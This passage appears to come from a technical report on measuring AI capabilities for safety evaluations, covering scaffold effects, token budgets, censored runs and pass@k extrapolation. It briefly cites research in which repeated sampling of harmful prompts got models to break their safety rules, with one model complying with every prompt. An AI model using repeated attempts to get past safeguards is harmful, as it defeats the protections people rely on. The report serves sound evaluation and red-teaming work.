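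Recent experiments compare scaffolds directly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which raises the odds of solving a task by a factor of about 1.5.

METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such advantage. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks one. When METR recomputed the time horizons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of them, and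 Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant.

METR's checks make this result more convincing. The researcher looked for tasks on which the commercial agents did much worse than METR's scaffolds, and found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Fixing this mainly helped the commercial agents, since the search had started from their failures, but they still did not outperform METR's scaffolds. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, in case it needed more, barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

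The result may not apply to commercial agents in ordinary use, because people normally supervise them and METR's tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, though there was no user to reply. METR also thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agents not to give up early, could make both commercial agents moderately better.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Starace published his hypotheses, then tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, which is about a fourfold increase in the odds of success.

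That factor probably overstates what the planning structure adds. The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points, and leaving them out would overstate the gain if the fault occurred mostly on harder questions. ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace's third scaffold, which writes a plan and then carries it out, had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater scaffold. In his regression, the two multiplied Opus's odds by similar amounts, 3.6 and 3.3, so the tools may account for a good part of the difference from ReAct.

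The largest recent gap is GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, where a different scaffold raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at several levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold, but were all above 96% with the better one, even with reasoning effort set to none. A single number for the scaffold's effect would be misleading, because the gain was about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The better scaffold also cost less at every effort level.

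Mixing up the two conditions can badly distort a comparison between models. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, on which Astra scored 62.7%. It also acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison.

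### Whether a factor carries over

When an evaluator can't measure an amplifier's effect on a new model, borrowing the factor from an old model is risky, as Liu and Han's data show. In the table, mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and OpenCode adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. The repair tasks are from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, and the factors come from the published scores.

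| Model and tasks | Change of scaffold | Scores | Factor on the odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA tasks | ReAct to planner-actor-rater | 56% to 84% | 4.1 | Starace |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | Standard scaffold to Claude Code | 46% to 55% | 1.5 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard repair tasks | mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode | 46% to 60% | 1.8 | Liu and Han |
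| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 other repair tasks | mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode | 82% to 84% | 1.1 | Liu and Han |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 445 other repair tasks | mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode | 79% to 70% | 0.6 | Liu and Han |

The same change of scaffold helped one model and hurt another, and even for DeepSeek's model, the effect depended on the tasks. Liu and Han picked out these pairings because their effects were large, so the numbers may be somewhat exaggerated. Qwen3.8-27B plausibly did worse because some of its responses hit a length limit and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. An evaluator should repair such a trivial failure, and a repaired OpenCode might have a factor close to 1.

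Developers may also be making factors less transferable by training models inside particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, which would reduce the uncertainty over time. For Anthropic's models, this held only on the easier GAIA tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell as the models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with higher average scores varied less from scaffold to scaffold. Both results could arise because a strong model solves easy tasks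 in any scaffold, so the choice of scaffold matters mainly on tasks near the limit of its ability. Safety evaluations are likely to be about such tasks.

Researchers also disagree about how much scaffolds matter overall. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the opposite in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers software, science and web tasks. After adjusting for the benchmark and the price of the run, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for a benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

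The two analyses probably differ because they compare different kinds of scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used three competent general coding scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general baseline, and they say that a weaker baseline would have made the specialised ones look even better. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

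The leaderboard's benchmarks differ in whether a change of scaffold affects all models alike. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similar the ranking of models is under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Its estimates are 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, with wide uncertainty on both. A borrowed factor is more defensible on benchmarks where the rankings are similar, but even there, models may not all gain by the same factor.

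Before borrowing a factor for how much a scaffold or prompt adds, an evaluator should measure it on several models and on tasks like the ones of interest, and treat the spread in the results as part of the uncertainty. Forecasts that distinguish low from high elicitation also assume that such a factor carries over to other models and tasks.

### Are there large gains left to find?

Some researchers think elicitation now brings out most of what current models can do. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with answers that software can check, which should provide much of what a scaffold used to add. METR's two studies fit this view. In 2024, OpenAI's training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolds did, and in 2026 the heavily engineered commercial agents did not beat simple ones. Liu and Han also cite a study in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35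 successive releases of one scaffold on a fixed model. Token use nearly doubled, but the score did not improve significantly. On this view, most remaining failures come from weak reasoning, which a scaffold can do little to fix.

The opposing view is that large gains remain, and the history of the field offers some support for it. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only after its release, and developers still put more effort into building the next model than into exploring the present one. If nobody can name a large untapped ability today, that is weak evidence that none exists, because the same was true before each earlier discovery. Supporters can also point to ARC-AGI-3, where the most dramatic claim comes from a vendor. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a self-measured score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own scaffold, compared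 with an official score of 30.16%.

Part of this disagreement is about whether people mean the gap between test results and ordinary use or the gap between ordinary use and what is possible. OpenAI raised its ARC-AGI-3 score with settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official test result was well below what ordinary users could get. This is little evidence about whether ordinary use is also well below what is possible. An evaluator has to worry about both gaps. Using the developer's recommended settings should close most of the first, but the methods that might close the second may not exist yet.

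The comparisons that find small effects mostly involve software tasks, on which developers train their models intensively. They are weaker evidence about work whose results are hard to check, such as running a business for several months, because developers have had less reason or ability to train models on it. Evaluators can put a rough limit on the capability they are missing in such work by assuming that, with good elicitation, a model could do as well on it as on comparable tasks it has trained on. This assumption is usually cautious, but evaluators have to judge which tasks are comparable, and it provides no limit if training failed to bring out what the model can do.

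For a well-configured current model on software tasks, switching to another existing general scaffold seems unlikely to multiply the odds by much more than 2. There is no comparable basis for setting a limit for other kinds of work or for scaffolds that nobody has built. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show how scaffolds have improved over time or how much room for improvement is left. They expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now, but note that future models may build the tools they need. A more direct test would be to keep a few old models available and try each year's new methods on them, using tasks that the models' developers did not train them on.

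## Reading scores that rise with the token budget

An evaluator either uses a scaffold or doesn't, but a token budget can be any size, and each size has its own amplification factor. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget multiplies the odds of success by about 8. The factor for 10 million tokens would be smaller, and an evaluator couldn't infer the factor for 500 million from either success rate.

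In its note on metrics of model ability, METR describes a model by a function s(x), the score the model reaches after using x, where x can be tokens, money or time. When the score is a success rate, the amplification factor for raising the budget from x₀ to x is the odds of success at x divided by the odds of success at x₀.

### Four ways to summarise the curve

People usually want one number instead of a curve, and the choice of number can reverse a comparison. Take two invented models:

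| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Model Q | 20% | 35% | 50% |

Most published results give the score at one fixed budget, but the choice of budget can reverse a comparison. P leads by 10 points at 1 million tokens and trails by 15 at 100 million. Using a fixed budget matters little if the score levels off early, but readers often can't check this because the budget isn't reported. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied, and 42 gave no token limit.

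Another option is to raise the token budget until the score stops rising and report the plateau. This works for P, which plateaus at about 35%, but Q has no plateau in the tested range. A plateau can also come from the test software, for example if it handles long histories badly. A flat result is informative only if token use changed substantially. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, a higher reasoning setting changed GPT-5.6 Terra's score by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to +0.7). However, the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, about a twentieth of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the interval is compatible with a gain of 14 points per tenfold increase.

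The natural measure for estimating what an attack would cost is the token budget a model needs to reach a fixed score. P reaches 30% with 1 million tokens, and Q needs about 4.6 million if its score rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget. Q needs 100 million tokens to reach 50%, and no budget can be given for P. P therefore looks more dangerous than Q when the target is low.

The slope, in points per tenfold increase in tokens, shows whether using more tokens is worthwhile. It doesn't show how capable the model is, since a score can rise steeply from a very low start. Slopes also change. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points on its hacking tasks, but those gains must end once the success rate reaches 100%. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems,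 such as speeding up code, and compared their progress with a baseline of starting afresh repeatedly and keeping the best result. Several agents improved faster than the baseline at first, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than it. Extrapolating from the early slope would therefore have overestimated later scores.

For a safety estimate, the relevant score is the one at the token budget of the actor the evaluator has specified. The rest of the curve is still worth reporting, because that actor may be richer than the evaluator assumed, and tokens get cheaper.

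### How much larger budgets have added

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran the broadest comparison. They tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. When a run passed 130,000 tokens of context, the scaffold replaced older material with a summary so that the model could continue. The researchers added existing cybersecurity results from 71 hacking challenges and from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 20-hour network attack.

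| Benchmark | Top of the usual budget | Cap in the study | Gain between them, in points | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
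| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Hacking challenges | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five |

McFadyen and colleagues measure the small gains on software tasks from the most generous budget in common use, which for TerminalBench corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours. AISI's own summary reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, but over a different range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The median time limit on TerminalBench is 15 minutes, so most published scores could rise by more than the gains in the table.

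For the last column, the researchers treat a curve as having levelled off if its slope over the final doubling of the budget is below 1 point per tenfold increase, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over that doubling. This rule is stricter than it looks. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs per model in each feedback condition, two late successes are enough for a curve to count as still improving. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 runs, one late success gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. The rule helps catch curves that are still rising, but it can't reliably separate a slow rise from noise.

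Feedback also changes the curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and by 8.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker finds out whether an attack worked, but someone asking an expert question usually has no such check. Even without feedback, the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so the curve could not fall. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would have got worse results than the curve implies.

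### New tasks or fewer tokens

A newer model may score higher at a given token budget because it uses fewer tokens on tasks the old model could already do, or because it can do tasks the old model couldn't at any tested budget. If it only saved tokens, its curve of score against budget would be the old one shifted to the left, and an evaluator could convert old results to new ones by rescaling the budget.

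McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly in other ways. Reach, the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs, rose with each generation on all six benchmarks they analysed. (They left out The Last Ones, which is a single task.) Reliability, the share of runs that succeed on the tasks a model can reach, rose on five of the six. Newer models used fewer tokens on four, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Restricting the comparison to tasks that every model could reach gave much the same results.

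Reach and reliability are hard to separate. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run has an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, while a model with a 40% chance per run has a 66% chance. Under a two-success threshold, an improvement from 10% to 40% would therefore often look like a newly reached task, even though the older model could sometimes solve it.

Either way, it is unsafe to set a new model's budget at the point where its predecessor's scores levelled off. On The Last Ones, the scores of both the oldest and the newest model levelled off before the cap. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest was already completing most of the steps. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

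### When removing the cap breaks the measurement

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated time horizons with a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the cap, success rates were so high that the horizons became "impossible to calculate".

AISI's 80% horizon is the task length at which a fitted success curve falls to 80%. AISI's longest task took human experts an estimated 12 hours. If a model almost never fails on the longest tasks, the data show no drop in success, and a horizon of 20 hours fits them about as well as one of 200. A tight token cap makes the models fail on some long tasks, so the curve crosses 80% within the range of task lengths tested. But the cap also makes the horizon partly a measure of how efficiently a model uses tokens. With the cap,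 GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks estimated at over eight hours. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

AISI later published time horizons at larger budgets anyway, estimating roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million for the best current models. The 14-hour estimate comes from a statistical fit that discourages extreme curves, and it is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the results. Low token caps are reasonable for comparing models, but a safety case needs longer tasks.

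### Runs that stop at the cap

If a run reaches a cap of 2 million tokens without success, it has failed at that budget, but the evaluator doesn't know whether it would have succeeded with 10 million. Statisticians call such data right-censored, a term from medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. If T is the amount of work a run needs to succeed and C is the cap, the evaluator sees only the smaller of the two and whether the run succeeded. A run stopped at the cap shows only that T is greater than C.

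Other failures are complete observations. If the model submits a wrong final answer or gives up, a higher cap wouldn't have helped under the same rules. An evaluator who records how each run ended can therefore calculate the highest score that a higher cap could produce. When McFadyen and colleagues gave the model feedback, 65.8% of TerminalBench runs succeeded, 13.2% ran out of tokens, and the rest ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. If every run that ran out of tokens had succeeded with more, the score would have been 79%. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs with feedback hit the cap, so a higher cap could have raised the score from 68.7% to at most 69%. These limits hold only for that scaffold and its rule for stopping repetitive runs, since a better scaffold might have got the model to try something new.

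Token caps often differ between runs, which makes a simple average wrong. Suppose 50 runs have a cap of 2 million tokens and another 50 have a cap of 10 million. In each group, 10 runs succeed within 2 million tokens, and in the second group 10 more succeed by 10 million. Across both groups, 80% of runs are unsolved at 2 million tokens. Of the 40 that continue, 75% are still unsolved at 10 million. Multiplying these gives 60% unsolved, so the estimated success rate at 10 million tokens is 40%. A simple average gives 30% because it counts the 40 unsolved runs that stopped at 2 million tokens as failures at 10 million.

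This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses for agent runs that reach a 20-step limit. The method assumes that the caps were unrelated to the difficulty of the runs. If evaluators gave larger budgets to runs that looked promising, the estimate would be too high.

Token caps cut off the longest tasks first. On software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the length of a task thus multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. The true relationship may be steeper, because a task that needed more tokens than the cap allowed never appears as solved. The long tasks that need the most tokens are therefore probably missing from the data.

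### Telling the model its budget

An evaluator can draw the curve from a single set of long runs by checking which runs had succeeded by 1 million tokens, by 2 million and so on. McFadyen and colleagues used this method, which saves compute. The alternative is to start separate runs at each budget and tell the model what the budget is.

The results can differ because people plan around deadlines. Someone with a week to write a report may spend the first day reading, so their work at the end of that day would be a poor measure of what they could have written with only a day. Cutting long runs short can therefore understate the score at small budgets and make the curve look too steep. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, but adds that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

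The experiments so far have given conflicting results. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, gave a small open-weight model 136 short program repairs. A cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, cut its success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the model about the cap raised the rate to 57.9%, but adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length raised it to 60.7%, so the information about the cap apparently didn't help.

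*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with web-search agents. On difficult research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3% with a limit of 10 calls per tool and 12.6% with a limit of 100. With a running display of its remaining calls and advice on using them, it scored 12.8% with the limit of 10. Raising a limit doesn't help much if the model stops long before reaching it, and without the display Gemini made only about 14 searches on average when allowed 100.

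The display wasn't compared with irrelevant text, so some of its benefit could be the kind of accidental effect that Nabi and colleagues found. Knowing the budget probably matters more on long tasks, because a model with 100 searches has much more to plan than one with two attempts. Current frontier models may behave differently from any of these models. Ability alone doesn't guarantee good planning. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its remaining budget. An evaluator can check whether knowing the budget affects scores by running a sample of tasks at two or three announced budgets and comparing the results with the curve from the long runs.

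### Two models that look the same up to the cap

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 200 hacking tasks, with one run per task and a cap of 2 million tokens per run. Each model solves 5 tasks by 1 million tokens and 8 by 2 million, gives up on 30, and reaches the cap on the other 162. The evaluator doesn't know that with 50 million tokens, one model would solve 5% of the tasks and the other 50%. The stronger model can carry out long attacks, but they take at least 5 million tokens, so none of them succeed before the cap.

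The evaluator can conclude that each model succeeds about 4% of the time with 2 million tokens (95% interval of about 2% to 8%). They can also conclude that on these 200 tasks, under the same scaffold and rules, a higher token cap would give a success rate between 4%, if none of the unfinished runs succeeded, and 85%, if all of them did. They can't conclude that the models are equally capable, or that either one is unable to do the other 96% of the tasks.

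Extending the curve doesn't reliably predict scores at larger budgets. Between 1 million and 2 million tokens, each model gained 1.5 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, both would score 11% at 50 million tokens, which is about twice the weaker model's true score and less than a quarter of the stronger model's.

A better approach is to choose 30 of the 162 unfinished runs at random for each model and continue them to 50 million tokens. For the stronger model, about 17 should succeed. Applying that proportion to all the unfinished runs gives a success rate of 4% + 81% × 17/30, or about 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. For the weaker model, probably none of the 30 will succeed, and the evaluator could then say that the model's success rate at 50 million tokens is unlikely to be above about 12%. The choice has to be random, because continuing only the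 runs that look promising would overstate the success rate. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the extra work would cost between $300 and $1,800 per model.

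## Predicting the result of many attempts from a few

Someone with 50 million tokens can use them for one long run or for hundreds of short ones that each start from scratch. An evaluator can rarely make as many attempts as a determined user would, and may have to predict the result of 10,000 attempts from 100 or fewer. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

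### One task and many tasks

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

For a set of tasks, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Putting the average p into the formula gives a different answer. If every task has p = 1%, 100 attempts solve 63% of them. If half the tasks have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts solve 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall. With 1,000 attempts, the overall figures are nearly 100% in the first case and nearly 50% in the second.

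This error always makes the estimate of pass@k too high. Each extra point of p adds less to pass@k than the one before, so for a given average p, pass@k is lower when p varies across tasks. The estimate from the average p is therefore an upper limit, though often a very loose one.

When k is no larger than n, the number of attempts the evaluator made at a task, pass@k can be estimated without extrapolation. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from those n, that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 67%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average. When k is larger than n, no such groups exist, so the evaluator needs a model of how success rates vary between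 tasks.

### Where the scaling claim comes from

Much of the interest in extrapolating pass@k comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tests, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software-repair tasks. On the repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, which multiplies the odds of success by about 6.7. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competition programming, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, which multiplies the odds by about 380.

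Coverage, their name for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit most of the curves:

log(coverage) ≈ a × k^b

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and test. As k grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. Brown and colleagues are fairly modest about this. They call the evidence early and point out that some curves, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on formal proofs, don't follow the formula closely. Models from the Pythia family solved no competition programming problems at all in 10,000 attempts.

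They also found that models from the same family have curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways. If one model needs 100 times as many attempts to go from 20% to 60%, a larger model in that family should also need about 100 times as many. An evaluator could then measure the factor for retries on a smaller, cheaper model and apply it to the larger one, but the evidence comes from three model families that are now old.

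### Why the hardest tasks decide the extrapolation

The smooth curves are odd, because the failure rate on any single task falls exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law such as k^b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts designed to get models to break their safety rules. The failure rate on each problem and prompt fell exponentially, and only the average followed a power law.

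The spread of success rates across tasks explains this. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks with a success rate p well above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those with p well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), where b > 0, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions only such a density gives this result. The tasks a model solves easily do not affect the curve at large k.

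In the table, all three sets of tasks have an average success rate of 9.1%. In the first, every task has that rate. In the other two, the rates follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A smaller α puts more of the rates close to zero.

| Attempts | Same p for every task | α = 0.5, β = 5 | α = 0.1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 43% | 25% |
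| 100 | 99.99% | 79% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 98% | 62% |

The amplification factor for 100 attempts is about 138,000 for the first set, 37 for the second and 7 for the third. An evaluator who knows only the single-attempt score can't tell which factor applies.

Very low success rates are common on tasks with many steps. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that gets each step of a five-step task right 30% of the time. It completes the task 0.24% of the time and would usually fail all of 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model completes the task 17% of the time. Modest differences in reliability per step can therefore spread success rates over several orders of magnitude.

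Training can also raise the single-attempt score while lowering pass@k at large k, which earlier researchers observed after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training makes a model nearly certain to solve some problems and less likely than before to solve others. Suppose training raises the success rate on one task from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0.1%. The average single-attempt score rises from 17.5% to 45%, but the average pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 55%. The older version could therefore be more useful to an attacker who can make many attempts.

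The exponent b also depends on the benchmark, so a value measured on one set of tasks is weak evidence about the value on another. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to publish interesting patterns. They explain that Llama 3 8B was an exception because it complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard prompts remained and its curve rose faster than a power law.

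### A better fit from fewer samples

The most common way to extrapolate is to estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts made, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that all the points come from the same attempts. On a single task, the number of successes determines the estimate for every k, so a hundred points on the curve contain far less information than a hundred separate measurements. They also object that some points are noisier than others, while ordinary regression assumes equal noise, and that some sets of tasks follow no power law, or follow one only at values of k beyond the evaluator's data.

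The last problem can be severe. Suppose the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates at the start and the second at large k. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.08% of tasks will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 4%, about 50 times as high.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed fitting a distribution of success rates instead of a line. They sorted the observed success rates into bins and chose the beta distribution that best matched the counts. Kazdan and colleagues show that this method puts too much weight on very hard tasks and so underestimates pass@k at large k.

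Their own method skips the bins. If task i had sᵢ successes in bᵢ attempts, and success rates follow a beta distribution, the probability of that record is

C(bᵢ, sᵢ) × B(sᵢ + α, bᵢ − sᵢ + β) / B(α, β)

where C counts the ways to choose which attempts succeed and B is the beta function, a standard function available in any statistics package. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities across tasks and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The prediction is then

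pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

which is how the beta columns in the table above were calculated. A task with 0 successes in 20 attempts contributes differently from one with 0 in 2,000, whereas a simple success rate treats both as zero.

Because each task can have its own number of attempts, the evaluator can concentrate on the hard ones. For large k, it hardly matters whether a task has p = 25% or 75%, since the model will solve it either way. The method repeatedly picks the task that looks hardest, choosing the one with the fewest attempts when several are tied. Kazdan and colleagues derive the best allocation for a simpler estimator, assuming the evaluator already knows each p. The number of attempts should be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, tasks with a success rate of 0.05% should get the most attempts, and a task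 with a rate of 1% should get only about a three-thousandth as many.

To test the method, they used existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful prompts. They gave each estimator between 10 and 10,000 attempts in total, then compared its predictions with the full records. With 10,000 attempts spread over 128 problems, each problem gets about 78 on average, so a prediction for k = 10,000 extrapolates more than a hundredfold. Their method's predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

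The line-fitting method often predicted success rates above 100%, which the researchers cut back to 100% before scoring. This comparison may be a little unfair. The regression they write down fits a straight line, which has no upper limit, to the logarithm of pass@k, whereas the formula in *Large Language Monkeys* can't exceed 100%. The improvement over the binned fit is better evidence for the new method. It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the allocation of attempts, because Kazdan and colleagues could demonstrate that benefit separately only on artificial data. The benefit was large when a few tasks were much harder than the rest, and small when most tasks were hard.

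A beta distribution also gives no task a success rate of exactly zero, so the fitted curve approaches 100% as k grows. If a model can't do some of the tasks, the prediction will be too high at large enough k. Suppose a model has solved 78 of 128 tasks, with about 78 attempts at each. Failing all 78 attempts at a task rules out only success rates above about 4%, but a model with a rate of 0.04% would almost certainly solve the task within 10,000 attempts. The true pass@10,000 could therefore be from about 61% to 100%, and where the estimate falls in that range depends on the shape of the beta distribution. An evaluator should therefore report the share of tasks with no success next to the prediction.

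### Retries count only if the user can recognise success

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 100 attempts at each of Brown and colleagues' mathematics problems, it produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. But someone who doesn't know the answer has to choose one of the attempts. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. The best of these methods chose a correct answer for 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and only 41.4% with 10,000. Taking the most common answer can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because some wrong answers appear more often.

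The model's capability is about 41% for this user and 98% for a user with an answer key or a reliable test. Pass@k measures capability only for the second user, so before choosing k, an evaluator should decide how the specified actor would check an answer. Checking also takes time and materials. Testing a password takes less than a second, but testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks, which limits k to a handful even when tokens are cheap.

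Many checks are imperfect, and retries then amplify the errors of the check as well. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. A user who keeps trying until the test accepts something will end up with a correct answer with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 1% and f = 1%, this is 50%, and more attempts don't improve it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument in general and concludes that retries can't raise a weak model to the level of a sufficiently strong one when the test is imperfect. It also finds that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when wrong answers are penalized. That makes sense, because the model solves the easy tasks early, and the answers accepted later come increasingly from tasks on which it is almost always wrong.

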